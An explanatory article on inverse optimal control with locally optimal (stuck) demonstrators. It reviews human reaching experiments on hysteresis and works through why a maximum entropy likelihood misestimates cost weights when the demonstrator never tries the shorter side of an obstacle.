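# Locally optimal demonstrators and the errors they cause in inverse optimal control

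## Costs, local optima and inverse optimal control

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is the problem of inferring from a movement the cost that it keeps low. An observer records the movement of a person or machine, called the demonstrator. The observer assumes that the movement was the best available or close to it, and looks for a cost under which that assumption holds. Roboticists use IOC to teach a machine from examples when nobody can write down a good objective, and movement scientists use it to find out what human arm movements minimize. Machine learning researchers usually call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning.

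Suppose a demonstrator reaches for a target behind an obstacle and goes round the right side, smoothly and efficiently, although the left side is shorter. An observer who assumes this movement is the best available will infer that the demonstrator prefers the right side enough to make up for the extra distance. But the demonstrator may have gone right once, gradually improved that movement, and never tried the left. In that case the preference does not exist, and a robot that learns it will choose the longer route. *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature of a dynamic decision-making system* reports that people often repeat a higher-cost movement when a lower-cost one is available.

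### Trajectories, costs and optima

A trajectory is the whole course of a movement: the position and velocity of the hand at every moment from start to finish, together with the commands that produce them. A cost assigns one number to each trajectory, and lower is better. In IOC the cost is most often a weighted sum of features,

$$c(\tau) = \theta_1 f_1(\tau) + \theta_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, each feature $f_k$ measures one property of it, such as its length or the effort it takes, and each weight $\theta_k$ sets how much that property counts. The observer usually chooses the features and has to infer the weights. (Much of the literature speaks of a reward to maximize, which is the cost with its sign reversed.)

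The feasible set contains every trajectory that starts at the hand, ends at the target, obeys the dynamics of the arm and does not hit anything. A global optimum is a trajectory with the lowest cost in the whole feasible set. A local optimum is a feasible trajectory whose cost cannot be lowered by any sufficiently small change that keeps it feasible. Liberzon's textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control Theory* defines a point $x^*$ as a local minimum of $f$ over a set $D$ if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $f(x^*) \le f(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ that lies closer to $x^*$ than $\varepsilon$. Here $f$ is the cost and $D$ is the feasible set, so a lower-cost trajectory that runs through the obstacle does not stop a nearby feasible trajectory from being a local optimum.

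Every global optimum is also a local optimum, but a local optimum need not be global. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) mentions a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Adjusting the steering would not improve the trip, but taking different roads would. This driver is a stuck demonstrator, meaning one whose trajectory lies near a local optimum of the true cost that is not the global optimum. The cost gap is the difference in true cost between that local optimum and the global one.

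### How an obstacle creates a second optimum

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Liberzon notes that when both the cost and the feasible set are convex, every local minimum is global. A demonstrator therefore cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. For example, if a hand only has to keep its path short in an empty space, the only optimum is the straight line.

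Now suppose a thin bar lies across that line. The hand, treated as a point, starts 0.48 units in front of the bar, and the target is 0.48 units behind it. The bar extends 0.14 units to the left of where the straight line would cross it and 0.51 units to the right. The shortest path around the left end consists of two straight pieces, each 0.5 units long, for a total of 1.0. The shortest path around the right end consists of two 0.7-unit pieces, for a total of 1.4.

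The averaged path runs midway between the two paths at each moment. Halfway through the movement, one path is 0.14 to the left of the centre line and the other is 0.51 to the right, so the average is 0.185 to the right, inside the bar. The feasible set is therefore not convex, because two feasible paths have an infeasible average. Without the bar, the averaged path would have a length of about 1.03, well under the two paths' mean length of 1.2, as expected with a convex cost. The second optimum comes entirely from the bar. A string pulled tight round the right end of the bar stays there, although it would be shorter on the left, because it cannot pass through the bar.

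Engineers who plan movements for robots meet this all the time. Obstacles puncture holes in the free space, write de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, and a nonlinear solver then returns just one of possibly many locally optimal trajectories. They sort trajectories with a notion from topology: two paths with the same endpoints are homotopic if one can deform continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. All paths round the left end of the bar that do not circle it form one such class, and those round the right end form another. (Paths that circle the bar before arriving form further classes, but a full circle adds at least 1.3 to the length, and they play no part in what follows.)

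Which optimum the solver returns depends on where it starts. The basin of a local optimum is the set of trajectories from which step-by-step improvement leads to it, and for the bar there is one basin for each side. The mechanism is easiest to see in a model of human reaching by Singh, Berman and Nisky (2017), in *Stochastic Optimal Control for Modeling Reaching Movements in the Presence of Obstacles*. For a round obstacle of radius $R$ centred at $(x_j, y_j)$, the hand at $(x, y)$ has to satisfy

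$$-(x - x_j)^2 - (y - y_j)^2 + R^2 \le 0 .$$

This constraint is concave, and at each moment of the movement their solver replaces it with a linear approximation around the current guess. A straight line replaces the edge of the obstacle, and the hand must stay on the side of the line where the guess already lies. The solver can shift and smooth the path but cannot move it to the other side of the obstacle. Singh and colleagues accept this and store a separate starting guess for each side. They add that, for learning from people, the guesses could come from the recorded demonstrations. The demonstration would then determine the side, and the cost would have to account only for the shape of the path.

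Some basins contain no usable path. In an example from *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026), an optimizer starts from a straight line that enters the hollow of a U-shaped obstacle, follows the local slope, and settles on a trajectory that still collides with it.

### Which changes count as small

"Sufficiently small" needs a measure of size, and for trajectories the choice of measure matters. The usual measures of distance between points with finitely many coordinates all agree on what is a local minimum. For functions of time, different measures can lead to what Liberzon calls "drastically different notions of closeness". *Strong Minima and the Weierstrass Condition* (Loewen, 2026) distinguishes two of these notions. A path is a strong local minimum if no path whose position stays close to it at every moment has a lower cost. For a weak local minimum,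 the comparison includes only paths that also stay close in velocity.

Loewen's example is a point that moves along a line from 0 at time 0 to 1 at time 1, with the integral of its velocity cubed as the cost. Steady motion has a cost of 1, and no path whose velocity stays within 1 of the steady value has a lower cost. But if the point moves backwards at a speed of 9 for the first hundredth of the time and then forwards at about 1.1, the cost falls to about −6, although the point's position never differs from steady motion by more than 0.1. Shorter, faster backward movements keep the point even closer to steady motion and lower the cost without limit. Steady motion is therefore a weak local minimum but not a strong one.

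The long path round the bar passes the stricter test, because any path that stays within 0.1 of it at every moment must also go round the right end, whatever its velocity, and so cannot be shorter. In the reaching example, we can therefore define a small change as one that keeps the hand close to its old position at every moment.

People can search by large changes as well as small ones. If a demonstrator can consider reaching round the other side of the obstacle as a single change, the short path is a neighbour of the long one, and the long one is no longer a local optimum. Whether a demonstrator is stuck therefore depends on which changes they try as well as on the geometry of the obstacle.

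### From movements back to costs

In its simplest form, IOC means finding a cost under which the demonstrated trajectories are optimal. Far too many costs meet this condition. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best path, and a cost of zero everywhere makes all paths equally good. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) calls the problem fundamentally underdefined for this reason. There may also be no useful cost that makes all the demonstrations optimal, because real movements are noisy and no two reaches by the same person are quite alike. An observer therefore needs a model of how demonstrators deviate from the optimum.

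The most widely used one comes from a study of taxis. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had satellite-positioning records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, more than 100,000 miles in all, and wanted to learn how drivers trade off such things as road type, speed and turns. They looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features equal the average features of the routes driven. Many distributions meet that condition. They took the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that is no more committed to any particular route than the condition requires. The result has a simple form. Written for costs, the probability of a trajectory is

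$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-c(\tau')}\, d\tau' .$$

In the maximum entropy model, trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. An observer fits the weights by maximizing the probability of the recorded trajectories under this model. The model tolerates noise, and larger overall weights describe a demonstrator who strays less from the lowest-cost path.

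The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) state in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that $Z$ integrates over all trajectories consistent with the dynamics of the environment. The formula as written assumes that the same commands always produce the same movement, and random dynamics need a more general version. For the reach round the bar, $Z$ covers the paths on both sides, including the side the hand did not pass. A likelihood normalized over all these trajectories is called globally normalized.

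Taking logarithms shows what this does to the inference, since

$$\log p(\tau) = -c(\tau) - \log Z .$$

A cost function has a high likelihood when it is low on the demonstrated trajectory and high on the others, because every low-cost alternative increases $Z$, wherever it lies. Ziebart and colleagues wanted all trajectories to compete in this way. They compare their maximum entropy model with an older one that assigns probabilities to the choices at each junction, using an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The older model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third, because it weighs every route against all the others, not only against those that branch off at the same place.

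However, the observer partly chooses which trajectories the demonstrated one is compared with. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than all possible routes, largely for speed, so a route outside the class cannot lower the probability assigned to the route driven.

On a road map, $Z$ is a finite sum. The Pittsburgh network had more than 300,000 road segments, but dynamic programming can compute the sum by working backwards from the destination and reusing the sums already found. A moving arm has a continuous range of states. The observer can divide that range into a grid, but an arm with $n$ links has $2n$ state variables, an angle and a speed for each link. With ten values for each variable, two links need 10,000 grid cells and four links need a hundred million. Levine and Koltun tried the grid version on simulated arms and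 found it intractable beyond two links.

*Diversity in Action* (2020) calls finding $Z$ in large continuous spaces "the most daunting task" of the method, and *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still lists it as a key challenge. Researchers therefore approximate the integral, for example with a sum over sampled trajectories or a Gaussian around the observed path (the Laplace approximation). These approximations differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need, but for a stuck demonstrator it matters more that some include the untried side of the obstacle in $Z$ and others omit it.

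### A reach with two sides

A stripped-down version of the reach is enough to follow the consequences in numbers. It has a short side S, whose best path has length 1.0, and a long side L, whose best path has length 1.4, so that the difference in length is $D = 0.4$. On either side a single number $y$ describes how far a trajectory deviates from the best path of that side. The cost is

$$c = a\left(\text{length} + \frac{y^2}{2}\right),$$

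where "length" is 1.0 or 1.4 according to the side, and the true weight is $a = 10$. Each side is a basin, since reducing the cost step by step always leads to $y = 0$ and never to the other side. The quadratic term is an idealization. A hand that grazes the end of a bar can move away from it but not into it, whereas here $y$ may take any value, positive or negative. Both sides have the same quadratic term, so the simplification favours neither.

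The demonstrator takes L every time. The reaches scatter around the best path on that side with a mean squared deviation of 0.1.

To find what the maximum entropy model with the true weight predicts, add up $e^{-c}$ over each side. The integral over $y$ is $\sqrt{2\pi/a}$ on both sides and cancels, which leaves only the costs of the two best paths:

| Side | Length | Cost of best path | Probability of the side |
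|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.0 | 10 | 98.2% |
| L | 1.4 | 14 | 1.8% |

The cost gap is $aD = 4$, and the probability of L is

$$p(\text{L}) = \frac{e^{-14}}{e^{-10} + e^{-14}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4}} \approx 0.018 .$$

Under this model, a demonstrator with the true weight takes the long side about once in 56 reaches. The probability that ten independent reaches all take L is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

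The model does predict the scatter within a side. There, $y$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/a$, which for $a = 10$ is 0.1, equal to the mean squared deviation of the recorded reaches. One weight sets both this scatter and the odds between the sides, and its true value fits the scatter exactly but makes the recorded choice of sides nearly impossible.

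## Whether people get stuck in local optima

Under the maximum entropy model with the true weight, a demonstrator would almost never take the long side ten times out of ten. In experiments, people do repeat suboptimal movements, so the model leaves out something about them. But ten long reaches do not prove that the demonstrator is stuck in a local optimum. A demonstrator might also take the long side because of clumsiness, a sore shoulder or not having seen the other end of the bar.

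### Four demonstrators on the long side

The clumsy demonstrator plans to go left but slips. This kind of error could easily explain a single reach round the right end, but not a long series of them. If one reach in five slips to the right, and the slips are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten million. The observer can therefore test for random execution error simply by asking the demonstrator to repeat the reach.

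The sore shoulder is a cost missing from the observer's list of features. If the pain of moving left outweighs the 4 units of cost the shorter path saves, the long side is the global optimum and the demonstrator has chosen well. Observing more reaches doesn't help distinguish this person from a stuck demonstrator, because both go right every time. The observer has to change what happens before the reach while keeping the reach itself the same. To do this, they can slide the bar to the right until the left side is better even with the pain, let the demonstrator get used to going left, and then slide the bar back a little at a time. Once the bar is back where it started, the person with the sore shoulder goes right again, but a stuck demonstrator keeps going left.

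Now suppose a cloth hides the left end of the bar, and the demonstrator does not know that there is a way round it. The observer can guide the hand round the left end a few times and let go. This alone settles nothing, because a stuck demonstrator may also stay on the left, simply because that was the latest movement. So the observer guides the hand back round the right end and lets go again. Someone who lacked only the information returns to the left, and someone who is stuck stays on the right. (By geometry alone the uninformed person is stuck as well, since the long path is a local optimum of their cost. But it takes only information to free them.)

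The remaining case is a demonstrator who can see the left side, can reach around it and has no preference against it, but goes right because their last reach went right. Movement scientists use the term hysteresis for this tendency to repeat a previous choice of movement after another has become better.

### An obstacle that moves a little at a time

The best evidence that people get stuck in local optima when reaching comes from a task much like the reach round the bar. Warburton, Brookes and colleagues (2024), in *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature of a dynamic decision-making system*, asked 152 adults to move a cursor with a stylus from a start point on a tablet to a checkpoint 140 mm up the screen. A rectangle 30 mm wide and 10 mm high lay halfway between the two, and hitting it ended the trial. Participants had up to two seconds to prepare and then half a second to reach the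 checkpoint. They then moved to whichever of three targets matched the colour they had seen at the start, so they had to remember a colour while choosing which side of the rectangle to pass. A successful trial earned one point whichever side they took.

The obstacle had 29 possible positions, about 2.4 mm apart, from 34.2 mm left of centre to 34.2 mm right of it. Every participant encountered each position once in each of three orders. Between trials, the obstacle moved gradually from left to right in the rightward order, gradually from right to left in the leftward order, and randomly among the positions in the random order.

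Take the moment in the rightward order when the obstacle is 10 mm to the right of centre. Its left edge is then 5 mm to the left of the straight line to the checkpoint, and its right edge is 25 mm to the right. Ignoring the obstacle's thickness, the two shortest paths have lengths of

$$2\sqrt{70^2 + 5^2} \approx 140 \text{ mm (left)}, \qquad 2\sqrt{70^2 + 25^2} \approx 149 \text{ mm (right)} .$$

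At the start of the block, the obstacle was far to the left, so going right was shorter. Many participants who went right then did so again after the obstacle had moved, when going right was about 6% longer than going left.

Warburton and colleagues measured the effect with the obstacle exactly in the centre. They expressed it in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of going right to the probability of going left. They then repeated the experiment twice, with 20 new participants each time. In one follow-up, participants had to look at the obstacle for 1.5 seconds before they could move. In the other, only one target appeared and participants had no colour to remember.

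| Experiment | Rightward minus random | Leftward minus random | Rightward minus leftward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 152 people | 2.52 | −2.18 | 4.70 (4.28 to 5.12) |
| Forced wait, 20 people | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0.89 (0.11 to 1.68) |
| Nothing to remember, 20 people | 1.24 | −2.30 | 3.54 (2.54 to 4.54) |

A difference of 4.70 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 110. If the two orders lie symmetrically around even odds, participants passed the same central obstacle on the right 91% of the time when it had come from the left, and 9% of the time when it had come from the right.

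None of the three alternative explanations fits this result. Random errors would not depend on which way the obstacle had been moving. A fixed dislike of one side would produce the same choice at the same position in both orders. Participants were also not unaware of one route, since both were in plain view and they used both within a ten-minute session.

At the centre, however, the two sides have the same length, so nobody loses anything by repeating the old one. The log odds in the table show that history decides between equals. How much extra length history can outweigh is a different matter, and a model that Warburton and colleagues fitted to the choices allows an estimate. The model gives each side $i$ a value

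$$V_i = \frac{s_c}{c_i} + s_b\, b_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the length of the shortest parabola round that side, divided by 140 mm, and $b_i$ is a bias between 0 and 1. The log odds of going right are $V_R - V_L$. After each success on side $i$ its bias moves a fraction $r$ of the way towards 1, and after a failure, or a trial on the other side, it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. For the original experiment the fit gives $s_c = 39.3$, $s_b = 2.69$ and $r = 0.32$, so five successes in a row are enough to bring a bias from 0 to about 0.85.

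With the obstacle 10 mm to the right, the extra length lowers the log odds of going right by about 2.8, and a full bias from an unbroken run of successes on the right raises them by 2.7. A participant with that bias would therefore take the longer side almost half the time, compared with about 6% of the time without any bias. At 20 mm, where the left path is clear and straight, a participant with a full bias would go right only about 8% of the time. People in this task stay on the worse side for a few trials while the cost gap is small, and leave it when the gap grows. The reach round the bar, where the long side is 40% longer than the short one, involves a much larger detour than any these participants tolerated.

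A single previous trial was enough to influence which side people chose. In the original experiment, where trials came in random order, having passed the obstacle on the right in the previous trial raised the log odds of going right by 1.51, wherever the obstacle had been.

The forced wait nearly eliminated the effect. In the fitted model, it reduced the weight on the bias from 2.69 to 1.09, while the weight on path length barely changed (39.3 and 42.0, with overlapping intervals). People who had to wait therefore seemed to rely less on what had worked before, rather than care more about distance. This suggests that this kind of hysteresis is characteristic of hurried choices. With only 20 people the interval is wide, but it lies far below that of the original experiment.

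### Forced onto one solution, then released

An older experiment comes close to the test with the guided hand. In *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization, Determine Motor Behavior*, Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010) fixed each participant's forearm to a device that shook the wrist back and forth, at a frequency that fell from 6.5 to 4 cycles per second during each trial. Participants had to keep the wrist's swing within 3 degrees. Electrodes measured co-contraction, which is how hard the wrist's opposing muscles contract against each other. Without the participants' knowledge, the device adjusted the shaking to that measurement.

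The adjustment created two ways to succeed. A participant could tense the wrist strongly or keep it fairly relaxed, but at intermediate levels of co-contraction the swing grew too large. Ganesh and colleagues designed the two successful levels to have about the same smallest possible swing but require different effort. The relaxed level is therefore the global optimum, and the tense one a local optimum, for any cost that adds an increasing function of error to an increasing function of effort. This holds however a participant weights effort relative to error, so the experimenters did not need to know those weights.

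Fifteen people took part in the two main versions of the task, five in one and ten in the other. Each person did five blocks of three trials, alternating between free and forced and starting with free. For the first five seconds of a forced trial, the screen also showed the participant's co-contraction and a target of either 30% or 70% of the maximum. That display then disappeared and the participant could do as they liked.

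In the free trials, people mostly repeated what they had just been forced to do. They stayed relaxed after forced trials at the relaxed level. When the experimenters later forced them to the tense level, they stayed tense afterward, although they had used the easier solution a few minutes earlier. In the first version, the difference in effort was around 40% of the maximum contraction, which a person would almost certainly feel.

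At the same time, people were reducing their muscular effort. In the second version, co-contraction fell during a trial by an average of 0.25 percentage points per second. A fall of about 0.12 points per second would have kept the swing constant, so people were accepting a little more movement in exchange for less effort. They were improving the movement in small steps within the higher-cost basin, as the definition of a stuck demonstrator requires, rather than repeating a fixed movement.

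In the second version, the band between the levels narrowed towards the end of the trial, and during forced trials participants drifted back across it to the level they had used in the preceding free trials. Seven of the ten jumped up to the tense level. Crossing the band increased their error, which they could see on the screen, and they crossed it again about as often in the free trials that followed.

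When Ganesh and colleagues asked the ten participants of the second version about their strategy, eight said they had none beyond keeping the wrist inside the target. The other two believed, wrongly, that they had held a constant level. The participants had found both solutions without knowing it, so this experiment does not clearly separate a stuck demonstrator from an uninformed one. Telling them about the relaxed level might have been enough to free them, but nobody tried it. The wrist also stayed in one place throughout, apart from the shaking, and Ganesh and colleagues say it is not completely clear how the effect carries over to movements through space. Their experiment gives stronger evidence of a real cost gap than the tablet experiment, but the tablet experiment has the geometry that an observer of reaching would encounter.

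### Habits that are not even locally optimal

Some habits are suboptimal for reasons unrelated to basins. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) recorded the activity of people's wrist muscles and used it to compute the wrist's force in real time. When they altered the computation as if one muscle were paralysed, people activated all their muscles more strongly, including the one that no longer contributed to the computed force. When they made one muscle's computed force unusually noisy, people kept using that muscle.

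These participants were not stuck in a local optimum, because they could have saved effort without changing the computed force by contracting the useless muscle slightly less. If force is a weighted sum of the muscles' activities and effort is the sum of their squares, the problem is convex and has only one optimum, which these participants missed. This is a bigger problem for inverse optimal control than a local optimum would be, because even methods that assume only local optimality describe such a demonstrator incorrectly. The review *Learning us muscles* (2021) argues that people generally acquire "good-enough" motor programs by trial and error, then recall them and interpolate between them, without computing an optimum.

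That claim is stronger than the evidence as a whole supports. According to another review, *Neuromuscular control*, people reduce their muscle activity and energy use as they learn a new task, and measured activity is mostly at the low end of the range that would accomplish the task. The same review acknowledges that models which minimize effort regularly fail to predict how much opposing muscles contract together, and this co-contraction is what Ganesh's participants kept too high.

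### Where people plan almost optimally

People who reach around obstacles can also be very good at it. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012) had seven people touch a narrow strip on a screen within 600 milliseconds. An invisible virtual obstacle stood halfway to the screen, and a line on the screen marked its left edge. Participants earned two points for touching the strip and lost one, two or five for passing through the obstacle, depending on the block of trials. Fast reaches vary, so the best plan leaves a margin around the obstacle. But a wider detour made the hand's position more variable at both the obstacle and the target, so the margin could also be too wide.

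Hudson and colleagues used the recorded scatter in each condition to calculate which margin would earn the most points, then compared it with the average margin people left. Across nine combinations of position and penalty, the odds were about 20 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that people left the best margin. Margins did not drift during a block, so participants had not found them by trying a wide detour and narrowing it step by step. However, in the condition with the largest predicted detour, the actual margin was only a little over half the optimal one.

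However, everything to the right of the marked edge counted as an obstacle, so people could only pass on the left, and the experiment did not test how well they choose a side. Their paths on the left were nearly optimal, which fits the small scatter around the best long path in the numerical example.

*Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) left participants free to choose their route. It tested what people do when they must start moving before they know which of two targets is the right one. Their hands often set off between the two. Many researchers had concluded that the brain averages the two plans, but starting in the middle is also a good way to keep both options open. To separate these explanations, Alhussein and Smith put an obstacle in front of one target. The obstacle stuck out 2 cm from the direct path on the side towards the middle and not at all on the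 other side. When only that target was shown, all 26 participants took the shorter way, round the outside.

With both targets on display, an average of the two plans would have included part of that outward swing and brought the hand closer to the obstacle. Averaging two good paths can produce a bad one, just as averaging the two ways round the bar gives a path that runs into it. Participants actually steered away from the obstacle by 2.7 degrees. The averaging model's squared error was nearly forty times that of a model in which people trade off a quick arrival against the risk of a collision. In another experiment, 16 people learned to push against a sideways force that acted in one direction when they reached for the outer targets and in the opposite direction when they reached for a central one. When they set off between the two outer targets, they pushed as the central direction required.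 So people can choose a movement for how well it will work, even when their practised plans for the individual targets imply a different one.

These results are easy to reconcile with Warburton's. Alhussein and Smith mixed trials with the obstacle on the left and on the right, and the outer route was always shorter, so their participants never had a run of successes on a side that then became worse. Warburton's participants also tended to choose well when the obstacle's position changed at random. People are more likely to get stuck when a movement has recently worked several times, the situation changes so slowly that the movement keeps working, and they have little time to think.

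### The cost of planning a new movement

A defender of optimality can reply that repeating a movement is optimal once the effort of planning is counted. Turning the sight of a drawer handle into a pattern of muscle activity takes effort, and altering the last plan may take less effort than making a new one. Schütz and Schack (2020), in *Shifts of the point-of-change can be attributed to a lower mechanical cost*, accordingly define the total cost of a movement as the cognitive cost of planning plus the mechanical cost of execution. If planning a reach round the left end of the bar has a cost of more than 4 units, the next reach has a lower total cost round the right, and the demonstrator is not stuck.

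This works for one reach but less well for ten, because the demonstrator incurs the cost of a new plan only once but the cost of the detour on every reach. Going round the left saves 4 units per reach, or 40 over ten reaches, and needs no new planning after the first. Repeating the long side ten times is therefore optimal over the series only if a new plan costs more than 40 units. If it costs less, a demonstrator who considers only the next reach may still repeat the long side, since each choice can be optimal for that reach even though the series is not.

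The moving obstacle raises the same difficulty. Someone who expects it to keep moving right knows they will eventually have to replan and change sides. The best time to do so is when the obstacle passes the centre, because waiting longer adds distance and does not avoid the effort of replanning. Staying on the same side after that point is optimal only for a person who does not look ahead.

Planning costs could also be so small that they matter only when the alternatives are about equally good. Schütz and Schack cite earlier work that confines the reuse of plans to such a "range of indifference", and their data fit it. They rolled golf balls down nine lanes towards 54 people, who caught each ball with whichever hand felt natural. Right-handers used the right hand for 58.1% of catches when the balls moved leftward from lane to lane and for 55.0% when they moved rightward, a shift of about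 a quarter of a lane. Hysteresis this small in a demonstrator would not cause problems for an observer. But the range of indifference cannot explain the tablet experiment. With the obstacle 10 mm off centre and no bias, the fitted model predicts that people choose the shorter side about 94% of the time, so they were hardly indifferent to the extra length they accepted after a run of successes.

Reaction times are the usual measure of planning effort. In the original tablet experiment, people started to move about 30 milliseconds sooner when the obstacle moved in order than when it jumped about, as expected if repetition saves planning. After the forced wait, both the hysteresis and the time saving nearly disappeared, which also fits, since people could plan while they waited. The third experiment fits less well. With no colour to remember, people repeated themselves less than in the original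 experiment but saved more time by it, between 38 and 49 milliseconds. If people repeat movements to save planning, a larger saving should go with more repetition. Warburton and colleagues could compare only group averages, so this result counts against the planning account but does not refute it.

They attribute the hysteresis to the learning rule in the model. People continually update their estimate of how likely each side is to succeed, and recent successes raise that estimate, so hysteresis arises without anyone trying to save effort. The faster start is a by-product, because a person who already leans towards one side needs less evidence to decide. The forced wait fits this account equally well, as it gives people time to weigh the lengths. The experiment shows that such a rule can produce the observed choices, but it did not compare the rule with any version of the planning account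 on the same data.

Neither account easily explains a more recent finding. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, Schütz (2026) had 27 people walk between two poles whose distance grew or shrank in steps, and another 21 do the same in virtual reality. People turn their shoulders when a gap is narrow. If they reused their last plan, they would keep turning for too long as the gap widened and keep walking straight for too long as it narrowed. Instead, they switched posture slightly early, at 130.3% of their shoulder width in widening sequences and 133.2% in narrowing ones. The effect was very small, but it appeared in both groups.

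Schütz suggests that a large mechanical cost may push the reuse of plans below zero, since turning the whole body takes more work than moving an arm. But if people minimize the sum of mechanical and planning costs, a high mechanical cost can at most make them give up reuse and choose the best posture afresh. Overshooting in the other direction saves neither planning nor effort. Schütz therefore also borrows an explanation from perception research, where a repeated stimulus can make the next one look more different than it is. Learning from success, like reusing plans, would have led people to persist. The study has limited bearing on stuck demonstrators, because shoulder rotation varies continuously and nothing like a bar divides one posture from the next. It does show that hysteresis is not a general law of movement, and that an observer cannot assume a planning cost of some standard size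 and subtract it.

### What "true cost" means under each account

On the planning account, the cost of a reach depends on the reach before it. In the numerical example, the demonstrator's cost would be $c(\tau) + K$ after a change of side and $c(\tau)$ otherwise, and if $K$ exceeds 4, the next reach has no cost gap. Two identical trajectories can then have different true costs, and an observer who sees only the trajectory cannot tell which cost applies. $K$ also comes from having a human brain, so a robot that learned from this person would have no reason to adopt it, and without $K$ the robot should go left.

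On the learning account, the demonstrator wants the shorter and safer path but misjudges which one that is. In the model, the bias for the left side decays with every trial on the right, even though nothing has gone wrong on the left in the meantime. The true cost would include the actual risk of failure on each side, but the demonstrator acts on a different estimate of that risk, so the cost gap remains. Being stuck is then a mild form of ignorance, in which the demonstrator knows the path exists but is wrong about the probabilities of failure.

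A fixed hidden cost would also change what the robot should do. Hudson and colleagues suspect that, in the condition where people cut their detour short, participants weighed a "biological cost" of large movements against money, but they did not measure this cost. If the sore shoulder or the tiring detour is real, it belongs in the true cost. The long side may then be the global optimum, and a robot that serves this person should respect that.

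Ganesh and colleagues describe behaviour as a trade-off between motor memory, error and effort, which leaves open whether memory is one of the costs or a reason why people fail to minimize them. Both descriptions fit their trials, so the choice between them depends on what the inferred cost is for. The memory term is needed to predict the person's next reach, but not to make a robot do the same job well. For the reach round the bar, the true cost is therefore the cost of the movement alone (length and deviation with a weight of 10), and the demonstrator's history is part of how they choose a side.

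## How a globally normalized likelihood misreads a detour

The maximum entropy model has no term for the demonstrator's history. It treats each reach as an independent draw from all feasible trajectories, as if the demonstrator could pass the bar on either side. A demonstrator stuck in a local optimum does not choose this way, so fitting the model to their reaches gives the wrong weights. The gradient of the log likelihood shows the source of this error.

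### How the untried side affects the fit

Suppose the observer has a set of demonstrations, and let $\bar f_k$ be the average of feature $k$ over them. The average log likelihood of the weights is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_k \theta_k \bar f_k - \log Z(\theta) .$$

The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second,

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{1}{Z}\int -f_k(\tau)\, e^{-c(\tau)}\, d\tau = -E_\theta[f_k],$$

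where $E_\theta$ is the average over trajectories drawn from the model with weights $\theta$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = E_\theta[f_k] - \bar f_k .$$

The observer should therefore raise a weight when the model's trajectories have more of the feature on average than the recorded ones, lower it when they have less, and stop when the two averages agree. Ziebart and colleagues derive the same rule for rewards, with the sign reversed, and note that the problem is convex when the dynamics are deterministic. Gradient steps then lead to the best-fitting weights from any starting point. A better optimizer will not fix the errors that follow, because the observer is not stuck in a local optimum, even if the demonstrator is.

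In the reach round the bar, the single weight $a$ multiplies the feature length $+\; y^2/2$. Its recorded average is $1.4 + 0.05 = 1.45$. Under the model, the average length is $1 + 0.4\,P(\text{L})$ and the average of $y^2/2$ is $1/(2a)$, so the slope is

$$\ell'(a) = \left(\frac{1}{2a} - 0.05\right) - 0.4\, P(\text{S}) .$$

The bracket compares the predicted scatter with the recorded scatter and is zero at the true weight of 10. The remaining term, $-0.4 \times 0.982 = -0.393$, pushes the weight down and comes entirely from the left side, where the observer has no data. The left paths have a low cost and make up nearly all of $Z$, so the model's average trajectory is much shorter than the recorded ones. In general, an unvisited trajectory affects the fit in proportion to its probability under the current weights, so the effect is larger when the demonstrator passed up a better path.

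### One weight with two jobs

The weight $a$ sets both the scatter within a side and the odds between the sides, which are $e^{0.4a}$ to 1 in favour of the shorter one. Using one weight for both makes sense if the person compares the two sides before every reach, because someone who cares enough about cost to correct small deviations should also care enough to avoid a 40% detour.

A stuck demonstrator breaks the link, because they correct small deviations but do not compare sides. Their scatter alone implies $a = 10$. Their choice of side alone implies an $a$ as close to zero as possible, since at any positive value the model gives the longer side less than an even chance. One number cannot meet both demands, so the best fit is a compromise. Setting the slope to zero gives

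$$\frac{1}{2a} = 0.05 + 0.4\, s(0.4a), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

and the solution is $a \approx 1.6$.

| | Recorded reaches | Model with true weight, 10 | Model with fitted weight, 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Share of reaches on the long side | 100% | 1.8% | 35% |
| Average of length $+\; y^2/2$ | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.45 |

The fitted model matches the one average that the gradient rule requires, but it gets both components of that average wrong. Its trajectories are on average 0.26 shorter than the recorded ones, and extra scatter makes up exactly that difference. Even so, each recorded reach is on average about 12 times as probable under the fitted weight as under the true one, and ten reaches together are about 50 billion times as probable.

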